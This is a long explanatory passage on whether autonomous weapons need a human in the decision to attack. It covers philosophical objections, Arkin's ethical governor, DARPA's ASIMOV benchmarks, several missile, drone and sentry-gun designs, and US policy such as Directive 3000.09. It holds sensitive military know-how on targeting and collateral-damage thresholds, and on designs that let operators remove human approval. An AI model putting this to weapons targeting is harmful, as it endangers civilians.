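Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, made a different objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that machines have no morality and cannot die, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He wanted a human being to consider the loss of each life before deciding to end it. Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, and that nobody may hand this task to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in 2018 that how someone decides to kill matters, as well as the result. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest.

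But if dignity required a person to consider each victim individually, a great deal of lawful warfare would violate it. An artillery gunner may know only that there are enemy soldiers in a trench several kilometres away, and a frightened young soldier who shoots at a moving shadow is not thinking about the worth of anyone's life.

Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunner was at least capable of considering the victims, and that somebody chose the trench. But a commander who sends ten drones to the same trench has also chosen it. The argument is more convincing when a weapon searches for people nobody had in mind at launch, such as anyone with a rifle who enters a valley in the next six hours. The drone attack near Bakhmut falls between these two cases, because the Ukrainian side selected the area but AI identified the soldiers in it.

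Insisting on a human decision could also lead to more deaths. Suppose an attack by human operators would probably kill ten civilians and an autonomous attack five. Filler argues that a commander who knowingly chooses the less discriminating human method "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention". The five people who would otherwise have lived could reasonably object that their dignity was a poor reason for choosing the deadlier attack. If machines can identify targets better than soldiers, which is a separate question, dignity alone seems a weak reason not to use them.

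### The right reasons, and mercy

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that something would be missing even if a machine made exactly the same choices as an excellent soldier. They imagined a racist who joins the army to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet it still seems wrong to send him if somebody better is available. A machine does not hate anyone, but it also cannot be motivated by a just cause, so it resembles a soldier who feels nothing about killing.

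Filler replies that weapons have never needed intentions. The intention to kill belongs to the person who authorises the attack, not to the rifle or the algorithm. This is persuasive when that person knows roughly whom the weapon will attack, but less so when the choice of target depends on circumstances nobody considered. In any case, the three philosophers claimed only that a machine's decisions would be deficient in one respect, so saving lives might still outweigh that defect.

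Mercy is a stronger reason to involve a person. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but rarely requires them, so a soldier can decide to spare someone. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre gives a fuller account of the girl his team did not shoot in Afghanistan. She was perhaps five or six and walked a long loop around the team with two goats. The soldiers later realised she had been carrying a radio. Taliban fighters came soon after she left, so sparing her put the team at risk, but nobody had suggested shooting her.

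Engineers could program a weapon never to attack children, but rules cover only the kinds of mercy that someone thought of beforehand. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, and few engineers would have written a rule for that case.

People can also use their discretion to be cruel, as the men of Chosen Company did if the account Reed recalls is true. Filler accepts that machines do not seek revenge, but adds that they cannot recognise mercy. One solution is to let software block unlawful attacks while a person keeps the power to call off lawful ones. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to block unlawful attacks.

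### Arkin's ethical governor

With funding from the US Army, Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor", which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It is meant to restrain the robot, much like James Watt's governor kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's summary of the wider design, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, also includes ethical constraints on the robot's ordinary behaviour, simulated emotions that would change its behaviour after a wrongful act, and an adviser to tell operators what they are responsible for. The robot appealed to Arkin partly because it has no need to defend itself, so it could hold fire even if this led to its destruction.

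The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into short statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. It checks these against a list of constraints, each a prohibition or an obligation with a logical condition. One prohibition applies if the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The governor keeps the law of war in long-term memory, which people can change only with two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for each mission in short-term memory.

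The weapon fires only if no prohibition applies and an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, calls for an attack. Holding fire by default protects people when no order covers the situation, but not when the weapon lacks a relevant fact. If neither the sensors nor the map show a hospital, nothing triggers the prohibition on attacking it.

The proportionality step comes last. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition and keeps the one that would do the least harm. Then it checks whether that harm is acceptable for a target of that importance:

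| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the harm is too great, the software checks a less effective weapon, and if no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack. Computers are good at this kind of search, and it could help attackers meet their legal duty to take precautions. But people make the moral evaluation when they set the values in the table, deciding that a target rated 2 justifies "low" damage and what "low" means. Arkin's team described the values in its own table as purely hypothetical.

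The team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft's controller proposed attacking enemy soldiers who had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The team had rated such targets at 2, in effect classing those people as low collateral damage.

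A person must authorise lethal force and accept responsibility before the governor permits any attack. The design also lets operators override constraints. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Such a record partly meets Sparrow's objection, because investigators could see who had accepted responsibility and what the software had recommended.

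Arkin's team never showed that the governor could get reliable facts from a battlefield. It assumed that accurate identification was possible and left the methods for combining evidence to be worked out later. The combine harvester that the recogniser mistook for a tank would have reached the governor as an identified target. The software is designed to notify friendly forces to take enemies prisoner when they surrender or are wounded, but this works only if the sensors recognise the surrender or injury. Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon.

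Later researchers have tried to get moral weights from data. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) wanted commanders to run far more simulations than people could judge one by one. A person would approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose between the best options afterwards. In between, software would calculate each attribute's weight from how its values vary across the simulations. These attributes might include casualties or risk to troops.

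How much a harm varies between options is a poor guide to its moral importance. In the team's example, casualties that are high in every scenario should get less weight because they contribute less to the decision. That makes sense for ranking options, since a harm that is the same in all of them cannot favour any, but it could hide that every option is terrible.

The team's first formula also seems to contradict its stated aim of not giving a high weight to an attribute that varies by similar amounts under every course of action. The formula uses entropy, which is highest when the amounts are equal. With two courses of action, an attribute with the same variance under both scores 1, while one whose variance is split 90 to 10 scores about 0.47. If these are the only two attributes, the first gets 68% of the weight.

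### ASIMOV: measuring ethical difficulty

In 2024 DARPA started a programme to test the ethics of autonomous weapons, but not to build them. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), called for ways to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to act in it. These measures were modelled on the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to rate the maturity of equipment. Contractors would break down the Pentagon's five AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a simulator can measure.

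DARPA planned two phases over 24 months. In the first, evaluators would check how many situations each benchmark could assess and how much its scores changed when a scenario changed slightly. In the second, they would check whether a simpler version could keep 90% of that coverage. Seven contractors had received awards by December 2024, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and his colleagues work. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in DARPA's announcement (2024).

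DARPA's official programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists no results. The most informative test so far is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark by researchers from the software company Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and Duality AI. *REBAR* rates the ethical difficulty of simulated scenarios from 0 to 100 and records whether a system passes each test. The research group overlaps with one contractor's team, since Kitware (2024) had already announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract with partners including the other two organisations.

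The example for spotting vehicles rates the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude separately, then takes the lowest rating as the difficulty of the scenario. A flight at noon in the thickest fog rates only 10 because the light is perfect. This stops developers from claiming too much for a successful test, but it is a strange way to describe the task's difficulty. Fog also makes it harder to see rather than harder to decide what is right. DARPA had said in its call for proposals that the aim was to understand how weapons reason about ethical situations, not to measure how well they detect objects.

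The difficulty score also needs to be read alongside the separate pass rate, because it leaves out failed tests. In the team's worked example, when a system fails an easy test, its difficulty score rises from 30 to 50 while its pass rate falls from 100% to about 67%.

Diller and colleagues tested a simple program that flew a simulated quadcopter in search of military equipment, such as a mobile radar. The 215 test scenarios varied in the direction of approach, the concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone was good at classifying civilians and enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier scenarios. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

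So the drone could recognise bystanders but failed to take them into account. The team's listed conditions for engagement cover the recogniser's confidence and its consistency across several views, but not who is standing nearby. This is good evidence that disambiguation and moral evaluation are separate jobs, but little evidence about whether a better program could do both. A rule against marking targets near bystanders would presumably have improved the results, but it would be a fixed prohibition like those in Arkin's governor. The program would still not judge when a target is important enough to justify the risk.

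*WARBENCH* (2026) tests language models on 136 military scenarios, some of which involve human shields, cultural sites or proportionality. Any such test needs someone to decide which answers are right, so a high score on proportionality would mainly show that the model agrees with that person. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes West Point cadets working with software that gives people an ethical score for their tactical decisions about using autonomous weapons. Someone has to decide which answers are right there too, although the cadets can dispute their scores.

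### Deciding at launch or at the moment of attack

Mercy is the strictest requirement. Orwell could spare the man holding up his trousers only because he saw him, so an operator who is to show mercy needs a current picture of the target and a way to stop the attack. The broader requirement to act for the right reasons is easier to meet in advance, since a commander can have good reasons for attacking a known target when the weapon is launched.

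A commander can also be responsible through a decision made earlier, provided that the commander knows how the weapon behaves in places like the one where it is going. If nobody knows that, investigators can name an operator who had a few seconds to react, but that operator could have done little to prevent the wrong.

How far ahead a commander can judge proportionality depends on how long the facts stay the same. A commander can judge an attack on a warship far out at sea an hour ahead, because civilians are unlikely to turn up. A commander who approved the midday strike on the apartment building accepted an expected 1.5 deaths. If the weapon is delayed until the residents come home, the expected deaths rise to 6, so either a person has to decide again or the weapon has to abort under a limit set before launch.

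The requirements of dignity depend on which version of the argument one accepts. If a person must consider each life, as Heyns wanted, then a weapon may not search for people on its own, but an officer may still fire a missile at someone already identified. If a person need only choose the group or place to attack, they can make that decision before launch. Neither version requires a person to approve the destruction of an incoming missile with nobody aboard.

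## Weapons designed or redesigned around an operator

Engineers and officers have kept a person in the decision to attack for roughly four reasons, which are not always the ones philosophers give. The first is accuracy. The seeker, the sensor and software that guide a weapon to its target, may be unable to tell what it has found, and a person might do better. The second is that a law, a government or an alliance may require it. The third is the moral conviction, held by some, that a machine should never decide to kill. The fourth is that governments and officers have to trust a weapon before they will buy or fire it.

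These motives often support the same design, but only the moral conviction would remain if a seeker never made a mistake. A better seeker would weaken the argument based on accuracy, a government can change its rules, and trust can grow with use.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In 1982 the US Navy began arming ships with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which had a range of several hundred miles. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, it navigated by measuring its own movements and used a radar seeker at the end of its flight to find a ship. A crew could launch it toward an area where Soviet ships might be, and it would fly a search pattern and attack a ship it found. In *Army of None*, Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

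The missile's seeker could find a ship but could not reliably tell a Soviet warship from a merchant vessel. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that the missile outranged the launching ship's sensors. A helicopter or patrol aircraft therefore had to find the target first. Unless that aircraft stayed to watch, nobody knew where the target would be when the missile arrived.

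This uncertainty grew quickly with time. The missile flew at about 500 knots, so it needed half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In that time a warship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so the missile might have to search a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle grew to about 2,800 square nautical miles. If there was one merchant ship for every 500 square nautical miles, the larger circle would contain five or six of them. Searching a wider area made the missile more likely to find its target, but it also increased the chance that the missile would meet another ship first.

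Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to approve a launch in anything less. McGrath called TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also disliked the waste, because a missile that found nothing was gone and he might have to fight again the next day.

The Navy retired TASM in 1994 without ever having fired it in combat. The reason for retiring it is partly inferred. McGrath is only one former user, but the Naval Institute's history supports him, concluding that the fleet could not then identify and target ships at such distances. The Soviet Union, the main enemy the missile was meant for, had also broken up by then. The airframe was not the problem, since the Navy launched 297 land-attack Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War, mostly at fixed targets.

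When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a radio link over more autonomy. The fleet could use the link to send the missile new information about its target in flight. But an enemy can jam a link, and somebody has to keep watching the target. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* points out that updating a missile in flight works against ships only if the aircraft or vessel tracking them can survive their defences.

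Norway's Naval Strike Missile relies on a better seeker instead. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, operators use photographs to build silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models of ships. The missile compares these with what its infrared camera detects to identify the ship's class. Kongsberg, which makes and sells the missile, claims the chance of accidentally attacking a civilian ship is close to zero. If that is even roughly right, engineers can remove much of the ambiguity that made officers distrust TASM. The operator still has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly forces are in the search area.

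### Brimstone

Britain wanted the Brimstone missile to destroy columns of Soviet tanks, but delays kept it out of service until 2005. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that the Royal Air Force wanted its jets to attack tanks without anyone having to keep a laser pointed at each one until impact. The missile therefore carried a millimetre-wave radar, which works through rain, fog, smoke and dust. The crew set a search area before launch, and the missile searched it for objects with the radar signature of an armoured vehicle.

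In Iraq and Afghanistan, the enemy drove pickup trucks. Defense Media Network writes that a pickup full of insurgents looks much the same to Brimstone's radar as a school bus full of children, while SIPRI reports that the missile can recognise buses and cars as invalid targets. Both accounts may be right. A missile that attacks only tanks can ignore every other vehicle, but that includes the insurgents' pickups. If engineers widened its targets to include pickups, it might also accept buses. Even a seeker that could identify every make of pickup could not distinguish fighters from farm workers in the back.

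The rules of engagement, a government's or commander's orders about when troops may use force, required a person to watch each attack until impact. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, also reported that the original seeker was incompatible with the rules for those conflicts. In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent operational requirement for a laser seeker, according to the Washington research institute CSIS. The first test shots had technical problems, according to Aviation Week's *U.K. Gives Brimstone Missile Second Sight*, but the modified missile entered service in 2008.

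Engineers fitted a small laser seeker into the missile's nose and kept the radar. An operator chooses a vehicle and points a laser at it, and the missile flies toward the reflected light. If the vehicle is moving fast, the radar takes over for the last part of the flight to help the missile hit it.

This gave up some of what the RAF had originally wanted. The operator has to see the target and keep the laser on it, which cloud or smoke can prevent, and attacking vehicles one at a time takes longer. RAF crews had fired Brimstone in combat only one missile at a time, with the laser, until NATO found a large group of government armoured vehicles near Sebha, Libya, in 2011. The crews then went back to the radar mode, fired about two dozen missiles in a salvo, and saw seven or eight vehicles burning afterwards.

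Scharre counts Brimstone as semi-autonomous even in radar mode, because it cannot circle and wait, so the crew must know that targets are there before firing. SIPRI lists the missile among the few guided munitions with some freedom to select targets. Both descriptions fit the attack near Sebha, where people chose the group of vehicles and the missiles divided the vehicles among themselves.

The best-documented reason for the laser is compliance with rules of engagement. *Precision Attack Weapon*, from the manufacturer MBDA, advertises a human in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". Accuracy mattered too, since FlightGlobal expected the new seeker to reduce targeting errors and harm to civilians. Army Recognition, a defence news site, relays a mission success rate of more than 98% for the modified missile. But if a mission counts as a success whenever the missile hits the vehicle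 under the laser, that rate is weak evidence of how often the operator picked the right vehicle.

### Harpy and Harop

The Harpy, the Israeli drone that hunts radars without an operator, can recognize its targets more easily than Brimstone can because they transmit. Scharre compares it with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a particular radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so its crew needs to know only that enemy radars are probably in the area.

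The Harpy's seeker detects only radar signals. It would not detect an ambulance parked beside the radar, and it cannot find a command post that emits no radar signal.

Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), later developed the Harop, which has daylight and infrared cameras instead of the radar-homing seeker. The operator sees the camera feed and decides when to attack or abort. An unnamed IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* said the camera and operator were a way of "greatly avoiding collateral damage". The source added that the operator can abort a dive seconds before impact.

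IAI probably wanted an operator to make the Harop useful against more kinds of target, as well as to allow more careful attacks. Its sales brochure, *HAROP* (2025), lists command posts, supply depots, tanks and unmanned boats as targets. A supply depot can look exactly like a civilian warehouse, and a seeker like the Harpy's could not find one. With an operator watching the camera feed, IAI could sell a weapon for all these targets without first writing software that recognised them reliably.

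The change does not seem to have reduced endurance, since IAI claims nine hours for the Harop. It did make the attack depend on a radio link, which the Harpy does not need. IAI advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, but this protects the Harop's ability to determine its position, not the pictures and commands that pass between it and the operator. If an enemy jams those, the operator can neither approve the attack nor stop it. IAI does not explain in the brochure what the Harop does then.

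### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

In the 2000s Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company, developed the SGR-A1, a robotic machine gun, to guard the border with North Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the gun's cameras and heat and motion detectors can spot a person about two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Its software can recognise surrender if the person drops a weapon and raises both hands.

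According to SIPRI, sentry guns of this kind recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the gun to treat anyone in the demilitarized zone, the fortified strip between the two Koreas, as an enemy. Velez-Green thinks this assumption is reasonable because no civilians live there and most refugees leave North Korea through China. But *Humans 1, Technology 0* (Dunnigan, 2008) describes a year-long South Korean test of sensors and armed robots that failed partly because the sensors missed refugees trying to cross. The account is thinly sourced, but if refugees do cross, the gun's sensors could easily mistake one for an infiltrator.

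Reports conflict on whether the SGR-A1 could fire without approval. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, a Samsung engineer, told *IEEE Spectrum* that a person and not the robot should make the final decision to shoot, although the same article reported that the gun had a fully automatic mode. Samsung told *Popular Science* that year that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots "cannot automatically fire". A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research described an autonomous function. Velez-Green considered the reports of such a function reliable but admitted that nobody could be sure. SIPRI later wrote that the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control.

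Many news outlets called the gun autonomous, but Scharre traces much of the coverage to the *IEEE Spectrum* article, so the number of reports adds little evidence. Samsung's denials are not decisive either, because the company made them after bad publicity. Scharre concludes that outsiders could settle the question only by inspecting the gun. There is better evidence of how the army planned to use it. Army Technology reported that in a 2010 trial, the gun alerted a command centre and an operator could order it to fire.

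Waiting for an operator slows the response. Suppose one operator watches several guns and needs 30 seconds to warn each intruder, watch the response and decide. If eight people cross at different points at once, the operator makes the last decision after four minutes. Someone running at three metres per second would have covered 720 metres by then, nearly the full range of the gun. Velez-Green argues that a gun that fires on its own under human supervision would cope better with such an attack and so deter North Korea more effectively. He concedes that the supervisor would probably be too late to save the first person the gun wrongly shot.

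Yoo's remark sounds like a moral conviction, but he may also have doubted the sensors. The influence of customers' trust is easier to document for a rival gun, the Super aEgis II. Its South Korean maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to detect, question, warn and shoot people without an operator. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers feared it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire and also give the command to shoot. The company kept supervised and fully autonomous modes, but said that all its customers used the one that requires approval.

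### Moral conviction

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a manufacturer kept an operator mainly for moral reasons. IAI wanted to spare civilians, which is a moral aim, but a good enough recognition system might do that without an operator.

Sir Roger Carr, the chairman of BAE Systems, made a clearer moral objection in 2016, when he called autonomous weapons "fundamentally wrong". BAE, a British company, developed an experimental combat drone called Taranis. It planned a simulated attack in which a commander on the ground would verify the target and authorise the shot. Clive Marrison, who managed the programme, said a person was needed because of the rules of engagement Britain had used in the past, but added that those rules could change. Unlike Carr's objection, that reason would no longer hold if they did.

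After press reports that Taranis might attack targets by itself, the British government promised that its weapons would "always be under human control" and said it had no intention of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. But British military doctrine at the time reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understood a situation as well as a person does, and classed the Phalanx gun as "automated". As Scharre points out, the government could therefore keep its promise and still let an operator launch a weapon that finds its own targets.

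### Current versions and successors

Operators still have a role in most of these weapons and their successors, but often only as one setting among several.

The Tomahawk has moved closest to what McGrath wanted. The Block IV land-attack version has a two-way satellite link that lets controllers send it to a different target in flight. In 2012 the Navy announced a plan for a new anti-ship version with better sensors and a radio. *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV*, a GlobalSecurity.org reference page, describes the planned missile as "semi-autonomous" but able to detect ships and tell them apart. Defense Industry Daily reports that Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer, also began testing a receiver that could guide it toward an enemy ship's radar signals. The receiver would make the missile less dependent on its controllers.

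Brimstone still has both its laser and its original way of attacking. MBDA (2025) lists one mode that uses the laser alone, another that combines laser and radar for fast vehicles in cluttered places, and a third in which the missiles attack several targets at once without further guidance from the crew. Scharre notes that the manufacturer had offered the third mode as a software change, so a force could stop using the laser without buying a new missile. In a 2013 test of the radar mode, one button press launched several missiles, which destroyed three boats inside a set area without damaging neutral vessels nearby.

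IAI still sells both designs. It advertises the Harop with a human in the loop, while IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes the older drone as "fully autonomous". A smaller successor, the Mini Harpy, carries both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. When IAI launched it, IAI emphasised that operators could stop an attack at any stage, according to the defence publication Janes. But IAI also lists fully autonomous operation as an option, leaving the choice to the customer.

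Accounts of South Korea's sentry guns conflict. SIPRI wrote that the SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017 and that neither it nor the Super aEgis II had ever been stationed in the demilitarized zone, because the 1953 armistice forbids it. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, claims that the army bought most Super aEgis II guns for the zone. It also reports that a remotely controlled machine gun failed because of a "system problem" when South Korean troops tried to use it after North Korean soldiers had fired at them. The report does not establish whether the fault was in the gun or in its connection to the operator.

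South Korea's shrinking population now gives it another reason to automate its border. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, writes that the decline makes it necessary to replace human sentries with autonomous systems. If the army still requires a human to approve every shot but has fewer soldiers to do it, each operator will have to watch more guns.

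## What governments require designers to build

IAI and DODAAM let their customers choose how much the operator does. American programme offices have less freedom because their weapons must comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Much of the directive sets requirements for what engineers build and test, although public debate has mostly been about the definitions.

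### The directive as a specification

The central clause requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. The weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail also matter. A gun that shoots down mortar rounds and a drone that searches a town for gunmen can therefore meet the same clause in very different ways.

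The clauses on interfaces require controls that make clear to a trained operator which actions the weapon will perform and which the operator must perform. The controls must also show the state of the system and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On a sentry gun, for example, the operator should be able to see at once whether the gun is waiting for permission or about to fire.

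A weapon must also finish its attacks within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar in a particular valley within 20 minutes, but the radar is gone. When the time runs out, the drone must not fly on to the next valley to look for another radar without asking an operator.

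These limits are meant to prevent what the directive calls unintended engagements, which include attacks on things nobody meant to attack and attacks that cause more civilian harm than the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department wants to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels", and notes that this does not mean removing all risk by never firing.

Evaluators must test the weapon in realistic conditions, check that it works against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A good score in familiar conditions is not enough. The radar network whose score fell from 97% to 23% when Shaya tried it on unfamiliar scenes might have looked ready for service after the first test. When engineers change the software after the initial operational tests, they must retest it to make sure that no critical safety feature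 has got worse. They must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in how the weapon works and in exercising judgment over its use. Commanders must also understand the weapon's limitations and how an enemy might exploit them.

Finally, many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. An approval does not carry over to a substantially different use. A drone approved to hunt radars in a desert would have to go through both reviews again if the Army wanted it to hunt trucks in a city. The deputy secretary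 can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but not the clause on human judgment or the general duty to test.

### Why nobody has to approve each attack

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official claims the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If being in the loop means approving each attack, the text does not support this claim, because it also allows weapons that an operator only supervises.

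The central clause only requires designers to make judgment possible. It covers commanders as well as operators, and the senior reviewers have to consider how an attack is planned as well as how the weapon is used. A commander who chooses the area, time and kind of target, and knows how the weapon behaves in such places, could therefore satisfy the clause without seeing the targets.

Some weapons that fire without approval do not need the senior review. A supervised gun such as the Phalanx is exempt when it defends a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, provided it targets objects and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only if they have no mode in which they are intended to choose their own targets. An attack drone with such a mode would need the review even if its crews normally approved every target.

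Just Security believes the American military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and the publication knows of no reports that one is in use. But the directive sets out how to get such weapons approved rather than banning them.

It also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to a person may therefore fall outside it.

### From 2012 to 2023

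The first version of the directive, issued in 2012, already contained the clause on human judgment, the interface rules and the senior review. The 2023 version changed "human operator" to "operator" in the main definitions. It defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow a machine to do the job.

Other changes matter more to designers. The 2012 version required a weapon to finish its attacks within the intended time, and the 2023 version added the intended area and other constraints. The department also added its five AI principles from 2020, set up a working group to advise the senior reviewers, and dropped a separate rule for uncrewed weapons that lose their radio link.

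The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons from the senior review if they defended a base or vehicle with people in it. The 2023 version extended this exemption to weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The original exemption was easy to justify because a crew under missile attack may die while waiting for someone to approve each shot. When the weapon is protecting an uncrewed vessel, a delay endangers only equipment, so there is less reason to accept the risk of a mistaken attack. The exemption still does not cover weapons that select people as targets.

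Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted it to be adaptable to new technologies. He was not especially worried about another revision because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

### An order to revise the rules

President Trump ordered that revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for yearly reviews after that. The new directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and fit a broader policy that they be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

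The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon would meet that definition if a supervisor could watch it and switch it off, even if the supervisor approved none of its attacks. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so it gives little indication of whether the central clause will survive.

No new version of the directive was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without announcing it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo about a proposed headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The memo set dates for appointing a commander, creating careers in robotics and starting operations by October 2027,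 but the milestones she reported do not include a revised directive. Unless a new text has replaced it, designers still have to follow the 2023 version.

In April 2026, without announcing it, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, where a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

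The chapter is a forecast and does not override the directive. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

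The forecast could still influence what companies build. An engineer who expects AI to initiate attacks in ten years has good reason to design an approval step that the customer can remove, as DODAAM did with its sentry gun.

### The Senate's attempt to write the standard into law

Pentagon leaders can change a department directive whenever they choose. Congress can make a rule harder to remove, and the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) describes the result as a framework that emphasises human judgment but largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

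The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, according to NOTUS, does not explain what that judgment would look like. It does require that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon must also give them adequate data to monitor it, and must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

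The record-keeping rule would be especially useful after a mistake. If a drone destroys a school bus, investigators could check whether its software took the bus for a military truck or whether an operator had marked the wrong road. The bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that engineers working on one weapon could learn from faults in another. It would prohibit using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

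The bill gives much of the work of checking compliance to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House committee approved a less detailed version, which tells the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion. In the summer, Liang called the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain, and NOTUS reported that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. Designers could therefore prepare for the draft but had no new legal duty.

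### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of how closely the developers of ten AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidance. Its auditors asked one official from each project about six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ reports that these tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but are not binding.

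Most of the ten officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

The ten projects are about 3% of the Pentagon's total, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so these numbers need some care. The six teams that identified risks may also have been more careful than the four that did not. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons after their initial tests, and the necessary sensors and data links are much easier to build in at the start than to add to a finished weapon.

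Developers also had few people to ask for help. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI division to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The auditors recommended fixing the shortage and clarifying the duties of the office in charge of oversight. The Pentagon agreed but had not made either change by 22 October.

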